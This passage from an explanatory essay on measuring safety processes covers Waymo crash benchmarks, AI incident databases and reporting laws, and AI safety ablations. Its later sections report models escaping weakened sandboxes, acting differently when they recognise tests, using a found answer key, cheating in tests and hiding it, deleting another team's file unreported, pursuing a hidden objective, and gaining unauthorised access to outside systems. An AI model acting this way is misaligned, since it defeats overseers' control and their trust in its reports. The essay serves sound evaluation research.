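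Vulnerabilities are also only a surrogate measure of harm, since most of the harm comes from the few that attackers exploit. The Android evidence is about a tool, Rust, rather than a standard. Rust works more like a guard on a machine than a rule that staff have to remember, so its success is weak evidence about whether the reviews and documents that make up most of DO-178C improve safety.

### What AI development shares with Android

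The evidence from Android is unusually good because there were many events to count, the protection works in a known way, and old and new code ran side by side. AI developers have some of these advantages for some of their safety measures.

Developers have plenty of accidents to count when the failures are common and fairly minor. The AI agent from Brindle, the invented company, had 60 accidents in a year, which is enough to detect a large improvement, but no developer has had a comparable number of catastrophes.

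Engineers know how some safety measures work, but not others. If Brindle writes software that blocks every payment to an unverified account, engineers can say exactly which payments it stops and look for ways around it. If Brindle instead trains the model to refuse odd invoices, the model may refuse most of them, but nobody can list the ones it will pay, and a fraudster might get one paid just by rewording the email.

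Side-by-side comparison is harder with models than with code. Google could add Rust to Android one piece at a time, but a developer that trains a new model usually replaces the old one entirely, and many aspects of behaviour change at once. The developer could run both models for a while and randomly assign tasks to them, but this would test the whole new model rather than a particular safety measure.

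The software around the model is easier to change piece by piece. Brindle could block unverified accounts for bank transfers first and leave card payments as they are. If fraud losses per million payments then fell for bank transfers but not for cards, the block would probably be the reason, although some fraudsters might have moved to cards.

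## Measuring accident rates of AI systems in use

Driverless taxis probably have the best accident data of any AI product. They do the same job as human drivers, whose crashes the police have recorded for decades, and American operators have to report their crashes to the federal government. Waymo, the largest operator, also publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can estimate how much safer they are than human drivers, but they can't tell from these figures how much of that safety comes from Waymo's safety process.

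### What a usable accident rate needs

A reported accident rate can change simply because the definition of an accident changes. Until June 2025, American operators of self-driving cars had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that an amendment then set a minimum level of damage for reporting. An operator's reported crashes could have fallen that month even if its cars drove exactly as before.

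Both sides of a comparison also have to use the same definition. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo notes that American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company's record shows how often its own vehicles crash, so comparing it with the figure of 1.9 would make the company look about three-quarters more dangerous, relative to human drivers, than it is.

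Crash reporting should be complete, or at least equally incomplete for both groups being compared. Human drivers don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, while a driverless car's sensors record nearly everything and its operator risks penalties for not reporting a crash.

Data on exposure, such as miles driven, are often missing. Operators of driverless cars have to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can work out how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates cover only the operators that publish their mileage.

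The last requirement is a fair benchmark. Tesla reports that cars using its driver-assistance system, which a human has to supervise, travel about 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with 0.7 million for American drivers overall. Tesla concludes that the system is about seven times safer than the average driver. But many American drivers have older cars without modern safety features, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) suggests that manually driven Teslas would be a better comparison.

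### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

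At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, but they were in three. Chance can't explain the gap, even though three is a small count. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85 per cent below 58.

The result depends more on how Waymo calculated the benchmark, which involved three main adjustments.

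**Road type.** Waymo's cars drove mostly on ordinary streets, so the benchmark leaves out freeways. It also covers only passenger vehicles.

Human drivers crash more often in dense city centres, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Suppose people have one crash per million miles in a city's suburbs and five in its centre, and do 90 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is then 1.4 crashes per million miles. If they did half their driving in the centre, as a robotaxi fleet might, their average would be 3. A fleet that did so and had a rate of 2 would look more dangerous than human drivers if compared with 1.4, but it would be safer than they are on the same mix of streets. Waymo adjusts for this by weighting the human crash rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drive there.

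**Under-reporting.** Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, so it divides the police figure by 0.68. This is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities. Without the correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not correct for under-reporting in crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

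Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, for example, but the figures for human mileage don't show the time of day, so Waymo can't adjust for it.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. It had 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent-model cars, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo.

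### An outside study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. To account for under-reporting, they removed minor crashes from the driverless figures rather than adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human ones.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that operators had filed between July 2021 and December 2024. After they removed duplicates, events off public roads and cases in which a human was driving, 736 crashes remained. They read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to the cars' expensive sensors. They judged that only 22 per cent would have been reported, even counting the doubtful cases.

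Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million. Teoh and colleagues estimated that Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For crashes with injuries, its rate was 81 per cent lower.

The judgements were subjective, but errors in them are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. For its true count to be that high, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they considered too minor to report. Waymo supplied the mileage, and would have had to overstate it threefold to account for the difference between its crash rate and the human rate.

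In San Francisco, the result depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent in all reportable crashes there, using the average human crash rate for the whole urban area without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives. Their human rate for injury crashes was 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. Waymo's correction for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5, and its weighting by location probably explains much of the rest. The IIHS figures don't rely on Waymo's adjustments, and they still show a smaller but substantial advantage.

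### The critics' case

In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who doubted Waymo's claims. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo's cars mostly drive on slow urban streets. The benchmark leaves out freeways, but this only partly answers his objection, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The human mileage isn't broken down by speed limit, so nobody knows how much this affects the comparison. The results also don't apply to freeways.

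Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues agree that this is one reason for Waymo's low injury rate. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag were also 82 per cent less frequent.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, looked at deaths. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. On this measure Waymo looks worse than the average driver, although it wasn't directly responsible for either crash. But two crashes are too few to judge by, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one fatal crash every 18 million miles to one every 520 million. Waymo accepts that it can't yet make a statistical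 claim about deaths alone, and Koopman thinks it will need about 2 billion miles to make one.

Remote staff also help the cars when the software can't handle a situation. Senator Edward Markey's office reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often this happens. The crash rate measures the safety of the cars and staff together, so this help doesn't bias it. But without knowing how often staff help, it is hard to tell how much of the safety comes from the software, or whether it would last if each employee had to look after more cars.

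### The retracted New York report

In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans argued that robotaxis should be compared with the professional drivers they would replace. Open Plans said in *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts.

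The calculation used three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 crashes by New York's for-hire vehicles in 1.75 billion miles. City Journal pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the New York vehicles. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of the three Waymo crashes, a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo waiting at a red light.

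The mismatched definitions of a serious crash were a bigger problem. For professional drivers, the report used a city category limited to injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability, but Waymo's figure included less severe injuries. City Journal noticed that New York's vehicles as a whole had about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, while the for-hire vehicles supposedly had 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones. If the for-hire vehicles had the same ratio as the rest, they would have had about 190 serious crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs.

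The researchers retracted the analysis, citing discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. In their revised version, they found that Waymo had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles and 87 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). The 87 per cent figure is close to City Journal's estimate.

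The researchers were right that the choice of benchmark depends on the question. A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace taxis needs to know how safe taxi drivers are. But even the revised comparison is between Waymo's record in other cities and that of drivers in New York, where Waymo has never carried passengers.

### A safer product and the process behind it

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, at least on the streets where they have driven. But this doesn't show how well Waymo's safety process works, because the human crash rate isn't R₀, the rate Waymo's cars would have had without that process.

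Waymo checks each new version of its software against set criteria and prepares a safety case before release. The public can compare Waymo's three serious crashes with a benchmark of 58, but those figures would be the same however many crashes the safety case prevented. It prevented none if Waymo's engineers would have released equally good software without it, but 20 if they would have released faulty versions that caused 20 more crashes.

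Waymo describes its crash record as a way of validating its safety process after deployment. The record does test a safety case's prediction that a release will be acceptably safe, because many serious crashes would have shown the prediction to be wrong. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the process made the software safer, since the software might have been safe anyway.

Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. This difference fits what the cars can do, since a car can watch for cross traffic but can't stop the driver behind it from following too closely. Breaking the record down by type of crash doesn't show whether the engineers' skill, the simulated tests or the release checks made the cars good at intersections.

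If companies with stricter release checks had lower crash rates on the same streets, this would be some evidence that the checks reduce crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, and driverless cars from Waymo and from Cruise. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But two companies can differ in their sensors, software and staff as well as their safety processes, and comparing only two companies can't separate the effects of these differences.

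Without mileage data, comparisons between operators are even harder to interpret. Teoh and colleagues judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. The difference may be because Cruise's cars had worse crashes or because Waymo reported more trivial ones.

A company could change one part of its safety process and compare the accident rates of releases before and after the change. Waymo usually pools all its releases, because splitting the miles by release makes each estimate less precise. Koopman would prefer companies to "reset the odometer" after each major update, since a new version may be much safer or more dangerous than the last.

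Both have a point. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from r₁ to r₂ per million miles, a company needs roughly

7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

million miles before the change and the same again after it. If a better process halved Waymo's injury crashes from the current 0.67, this comes to about 70 million miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it would need roughly four months on each side. If the process cut injury crashes by a quarter, Waymo would need about 330 million miles, or 20 months on each side, and it would update its software many times in that period.

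Minor collisions are more common than injuries, so a change in their rate would be detectable sooner, but they are only an indirect measure of injuries. A before-and-after comparison would also include the effect of any other improvement Waymo made at the time. Randomizing the fixes within the fleet would avoid this problem. If Waymo added a simulated test to its release checks and the test revealed some minor faults, engineers could fix them first in a randomly chosen half of the cars, then compare the two halves' accident rates over the same months and streets. This would measure the benefit of fixing the faults that the new test found.

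### Why AI incident counts are not accident rates

For general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents, even the product's accident rate is usually unknown. The main public sources are databases built from news reports, which by 2026 held thousands of incidents. Their totals combine three factors that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, say analysts need to separate:

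recorded incidents = exposure × harmful incidents per unit of exposure × share recorded.

A rise in recorded incidents may reflect more use, more harm per use or more press coverage. If the share of incidents recorded stays the same, it cancels out when an analyst compares two years, so the trend can be informative even when most incidents go unrecorded. But that share can change quickly.

Mengesha and colleagues illustrate this with conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two such entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each describing one death. For 2025 they found 12, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Only six of the 12 described individuals. Three reported safety tests in which researchers had provoked harmful answers, and three summarised broader evidence, including a statement by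 OpenAI about its users. The estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but much of the rise probably reflects differences in who published figures rather than a change in chatbots' behaviour.

Databases also record a larger share of incidents for some companies and kinds of harm than for others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Google's parent, Alphabet. OpenAI's products also have an enormous number of users and attract a lot of press coverage, so this doesn't show that they are unusually dangerous. According to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), the databases seldom include harms that build up gradually, with no single event to report.

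Even the number of news reports attached to an incident is a poor measure of how much attention it received. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer had often submitted most of an incident's reports. One such volunteer said they stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time.

A better safety process can raise the number of accidents a company reports. Suppose Brindle, the invented company with the AI agent, has 60 accidents in a year and publicly reports 30 per cent of them, or 18. It then improves its process and accidents fall to 40, but staff now recognise and report 70 per cent of them, or 28. A company could also appear safe by not looking for accidents.

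Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts estimate exposure and harm separately, and give no answer if experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. They classify a harm as "mitigating" if use is growing while harm per use falls, and take this as a sign that safeguards are working. The safeguards may be working, but harm per use would also fall if many new users made only low-risk requests, such as asking chatbots for recipes.

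AI agents and chatbots often lack a benchmark too. Human drivers are a benchmark for Waymo because they do the same job and the police record their crashes. Clerks who pay invoices by hand might be a benchmark for Brindle's agent, if their employers recorded how often the clerks paid fraudsters. It is much less clear what to compare a chatbot with when someone tells it about suicidal thoughts, because without the chatbot that person might have called a helpline, searched the web or told nobody.

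### What the reporting laws collect

Legal duties to report incidents could make the counts more complete. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion in which experts noted that incidents mostly come to light through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The experts disagreed about what counts as an incident, for example whether to include near misses or the deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended.

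Mengesha and colleagues describe the main incident-reporting laws. The European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of reports. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

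California's SB 53 applies to only a few developers and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It doesn't require incident reports to be made public. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow and takes effect only in 2027.

These duties cover individual incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement to report how much a system is used. The EU also requires companies to monitor their systems after release, which could produce figures on use, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Regulators may therefore get better counts of incidents but still be unable to calculate accident rates.

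The reports could still help to evaluate a safety process by showing where it failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies to describe the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. If several reports showed that reviewers had seen a fault and managers had released the model anyway, a regulator would know which step had failed, but not how many accidents that step had prevented.

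American regulators face the same gap with driverless cars, because operators must report crashes but not miles. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every operator report its mileage by month and location, and whether a human was supervising. An AI developer could similarly report how many conversations or agent tasks its system handled each month, by type of use and model version. Recording the version would at least let an evaluator check whether accident rates changed after the developer changed its process.

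## Testing safety methods directly on AI models

An AI developer can apply a safety step to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and give both the same tasks thousands of times. The untreated copy provides an estimate of R₀, the rate without the process, which researchers in hospitals and factories had to take from other organisations or earlier years. But these tests measure bad behaviour in invented situations, so they are informative about accidents only if models that behave badly less often in tests also cause fewer accidents.

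### How an ablation works

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component, such as a training step, and keeps the rest the same. Suppose Brindle, the invented company whose AI agent pays invoices, wants to know whether an extra round of training stops the agent from obeying instructions hidden in emails.

Brindle starts with ten copies of the same partly trained model. Five get the safety training, and the other five get an equal amount of ordinary training so that the amount of training can't explain any difference. Each copy sees its examples in a different random order, since the order alone can change how a model behaves. Brindle then sends every copy the same 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions, in a simulated office where no real money moves. Graders who don't know which training a copy received count how often it follows the hidden instructions.

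Suppose the copies without safety training obey 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 per cent of the emails, and the copies with it obey 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 per cent. The averages are 8 and 2, so the training prevents an estimated 6 failures per 100 attacks. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4 to 8, because Brindle trained only five copies each way and copies with the same training still differ. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would ignore those differences and give too narrow an interval, about 5 to 7. Sending more emails would narrow the correct interval only slightly.

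Brindle also has to test the agent's ordinary work, because an agent that ignored all its email would never obey a hidden instruction but would be useless.

The result of an ablation depends on which other safeguards are in place. Suppose Brindle also has a filter that removes suspicious emails:

| Share of attacks that succeed | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 8% | 2% |
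| With safety training | 2% | 1.5% |

Removing either safeguard alone from the full system raises the rate by only half a percentage point, but removing both would raise it to 8 per cent. A manager who tested only the single removals might conclude that neither safeguard does much and drop both.

A developer that can't afford to train many copies of a model can test one copy just before and just after the safety step. However, the difference between the two results includes any effect that other additional training would also have had, and testing one copy doesn't show how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training.

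### Safeguards around the model

Safeguards outside the model are easier to test because the developer can switch them on and off without retraining the model. Sandboxes, for example, are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment. The models get routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases.

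The researchers tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it tools to report and view weaknesses in the sandbox, and using auto mode, a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. They report that simple safeguards reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. A reduction that large would lower a starting rate of 25 per cent to 1 per cent.

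Because the comparison keeps the model the same, a general improvement in Claude can't explain the fall. However, "up to" means that 96 per cent was the best result, not the typical one. Anthropic also used the test to tune auto mode, and safeguards usually do better on the scenarios they were tuned on than on new ones. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, so the safeguards might prevent a larger or smaller share of escapes in ordinary work.

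### Training against covert behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the people they work for. The trained models took fewer covert actions in tests. But *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training also made the models more aware of their situation, including whether they were in a test. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse in real use.

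OpenAI and Apollo Research examined whether models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they added such reasoning. Recognising the test therefore caused at least some of the good behaviour.

To work out how much of the improvement is genuine, researchers need to suppress this reasoning both before and after the training. Invented figures show why:

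| Covert actions | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| Test with recognition suppressed | 12% | 5% | 58% |

In this example the training works, but less well than the ordinary test suggests. Comparing the 10 per cent in the top row with the 5 per cent in the bottom row would understate the reduction, at 50 per cent, because the untrained model also behaved somewhat better when it recognised the test. Even the 58 per cent might not apply to real use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

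### When models recognise tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use the evaluation differential:

evaluation differential = rate in tests − rate in use.

In one example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, and the developer accepts anything up to 10 per cent. If the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25 per cent of the time in use, and the developer has approved a model that it should have rejected. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal this, because it only makes the 5 per cent estimate more precise.

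Some test results are still useful when a model recognises that it is being tested. If it steals a password, for example, the test shows that it can. Recognition casts much more doubt on the claim that the model rarely steals passwords, because the model may behave differently during a test it recognises.

Models recognise tests fairly often. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal representations and found signs of recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16 per cent of tests for destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. They also describe how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking the web-research benchmark BrowseComp, guessed which benchmark it was, found the answer key and used it.

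A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, so evaluators need to know how recognition affects behaviour as well as how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this awareness to have shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

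An ablation may still show correctly which copy is safer if both copies recognise tests equally often and react in the same way. The comparison is most likely to mislead when the safety step itself makes the model more likely to recognise tests, as the training against covert actions did. Evaluators can reduce the problem by rebuilding test tasks to look like real ones and checking whether people can tell the two apart without being told which is which, though a model may notice clues that people miss.

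### Comparing one version with the next

Most published figures compare different models rather than two copies of one model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

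This is a fall of 92 per cent, and it is good evidence that the newer model behaves better on this test. It doesn't show which of Anthropic's safety activities caused the improvement, or whether any of them did. Mythos 5.1 came out between the two models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. A model that is better at finding a legitimate way to finish a task has less need for outside credentials or files. Part of the fall could also be because the newer model recognises the test more often.

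Another Claude model, Opus 5.5, used credentials or files from outside in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. The cause of the difference may therefore not be specific to Mythos 5.2. Outsiders have little information about what the cause was. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the description of training in the model's system card (Anthropic's published report on its tests) and the descriptions in earlier cards.

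A new version can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on the company's standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5. Anyone who credits a safety process with the improvements also has to count the results that got worse.

Small changes between versions may be due to chance. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for the answers. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 54 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). If the runs were independent, two models with the same underlying rate would show a gap as large as the one between 67 and 54 about one time in five.

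The same tests showed that counting failures can be difficult. Some models didn't admit to cheating when the researchers asked, and examining their written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. If a developer trained a model to stop mentioning its cheating, an evaluator who relied on the written reasoning would record an improvement even if the model cheated as much as before.

Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1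 per cent and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Better safety processes might be part of the reason, but differences in size, purpose or training must also matter a great deal. Two of Google's models had rates of 8.0 and 62.8 per cent, and a company-wide process can't by itself explain such a large gap.

Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A rate of about 4 per cent could mean that a model occasionally cheats in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one and almost never in the other 24. The two cases would need different fixes, and would lead to different accident rates if customers often gave the model tasks like the one where it always cheats. Repeating each scenario more times would help tell the two cases apart, but only new scenarios could show how the model behaves in other situations.

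### Looking for planted faults

Ablations suit safety steps that change a model's behaviour. Audits and reviews are meant to find faults, so a developer can test them by planting known faults in a system and counting how many the audit or review finds. This is called a planted-fault test.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. It tried to get high scores from the automated systems that rate answers during training, even where it had learned that those systems made mistakes. For example, it had learned that they gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and didn't find it.

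Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, a detection rate of 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 per cent. All four were looking for the same fault, so even a precise rate would apply only to that fault. The exercise shows that an audit can find a hidden objective and suggests that access to the model's internals and data helps, but it doesn't show what share of hidden objectives audits would find.

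To estimate that share, a developer has to plant many different faults. Suppose Brindle plants 20 in its agent, and its hazard review finds 12 of them along with 9 natural faults that nobody had planted. The detection rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. If the review is equally good at finding natural faults, the agent had about

9 ÷ 0.6 = 15

of them, and the review missed six. If natural faults are only half as easy to find, the agent had about 30 and the review missed 21.

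Natural faults may well be harder to find than planted ones. The person who plants a fault has to think of it first, and reviewers from the same field are likely to think of similar ones. A strange habit deliberately trained into a model may also leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually during ordinary training. Reviewers who know they are in an exercise expect to find something and keep looking, whereas a reviewer who has seen 50 harmless releases may not. But a carefully concealed planted fault could be harder to find than most natural ones.

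Brindle could make the test more realistic by reintroducing faults from its own past releases and slipping them into routine reviews without warning. It could also include some agents with no planted faults, to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms. This matters because a team that reports a hidden objective in every model will find all the planted ones, but its reports won't help anyone tell which models have one.

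Real incidents provide a rough check on detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Staff later found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. The search therefore found three of the four known incidents, though its true detection rate would be lower if others remain undiscovered.

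Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four incidents again, but no others as severe. Even if the incidents were independent, finding four out of four would be compatible with a detection rate as low as 40 per cent. They were not independent, because all four happened in tests from the same outside partner, in which a mistake had connected the models to the internet. A scan that finds one such incident will probably find the others, but may still miss a different kind.

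### When a test score can stand in for accidents

In all these experiments, a test result is a surrogate for accidents. Medical researchers have long used surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as blood pressure that replace outcomes such as strokes. One surrogate that failed was the suppression of irregular heartbeats. Patients who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took patients whose irregular heartbeats one of two such drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

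The irregular heartbeats predicted death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways. A surrogate is fully valid for a treatment only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In practice, researchers check across many trials whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure does well on this test, since many different drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. But a new kind of drug could still lower blood pressure and cause harm in some other way.

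The same reasoning applies to Brindle's 1,000 emails. Agents that obey more of them may also lose more money to fraudsters. But if Brindle trained its agent on those emails, the agent's score could improve even if it got no better at resisting new tricks.

AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, seldom come with evidence that they predict harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81 per cent test only risks defined in advance, and 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail results. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 68 per cent use single exchanges, although many real harms develop over a long conversation. The reviewers warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

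Yu and colleagues suggest one way to bring scores closer to real risk, which is to allow for how often people make each kind of request:

harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries that ask for them.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those about hateful content. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries were about self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were about hateful content. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of test requests the model didn't refuse gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful content, although the refusal rates look similar. These estimates don't account for severity, and one harmful answer about self-harm could do more damage than seven hateful ones.

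A model's safety score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety work. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose with capability. Those models are now obsolete, but the problem remains for anyone who compares one version of a model with the next. If a more capable model gets a better safety score anyway, the improvement resembles a background trend, which a developer could present as the result of its safety process. Comparing equally capable copies of a model avoids this problem.

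Developers also often test something slightly different from what people use. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to the same OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and through the interface for programmers. They asked each question three times in each setting. The answers to as many as 21 per cent of the questions varied between repetitions, and turning on web search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. A safety step that improves a benchmark score by 3 points could easily have a smaller effect than turning on web search.

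To check whether a test score predicts accidents, researchers would need accident rates for the same systems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on Gray Swan's cheating rates. Its title assumes such a link, but nobody can check it without knowing how often these agents cause harm at work. For common accidents, Brindle could check its own test by trying several safety steps on randomly chosen groups of clients. It could then see whether the steps that most reduced failures on the forged emails also most reduced losses to fraud. If they did, Brindle could judge similar steps by the test alone, at least for this kind of fraud, though even a perfect score would be little evidence about much rarer harm.

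## Using near misses and small failures to predict large ones

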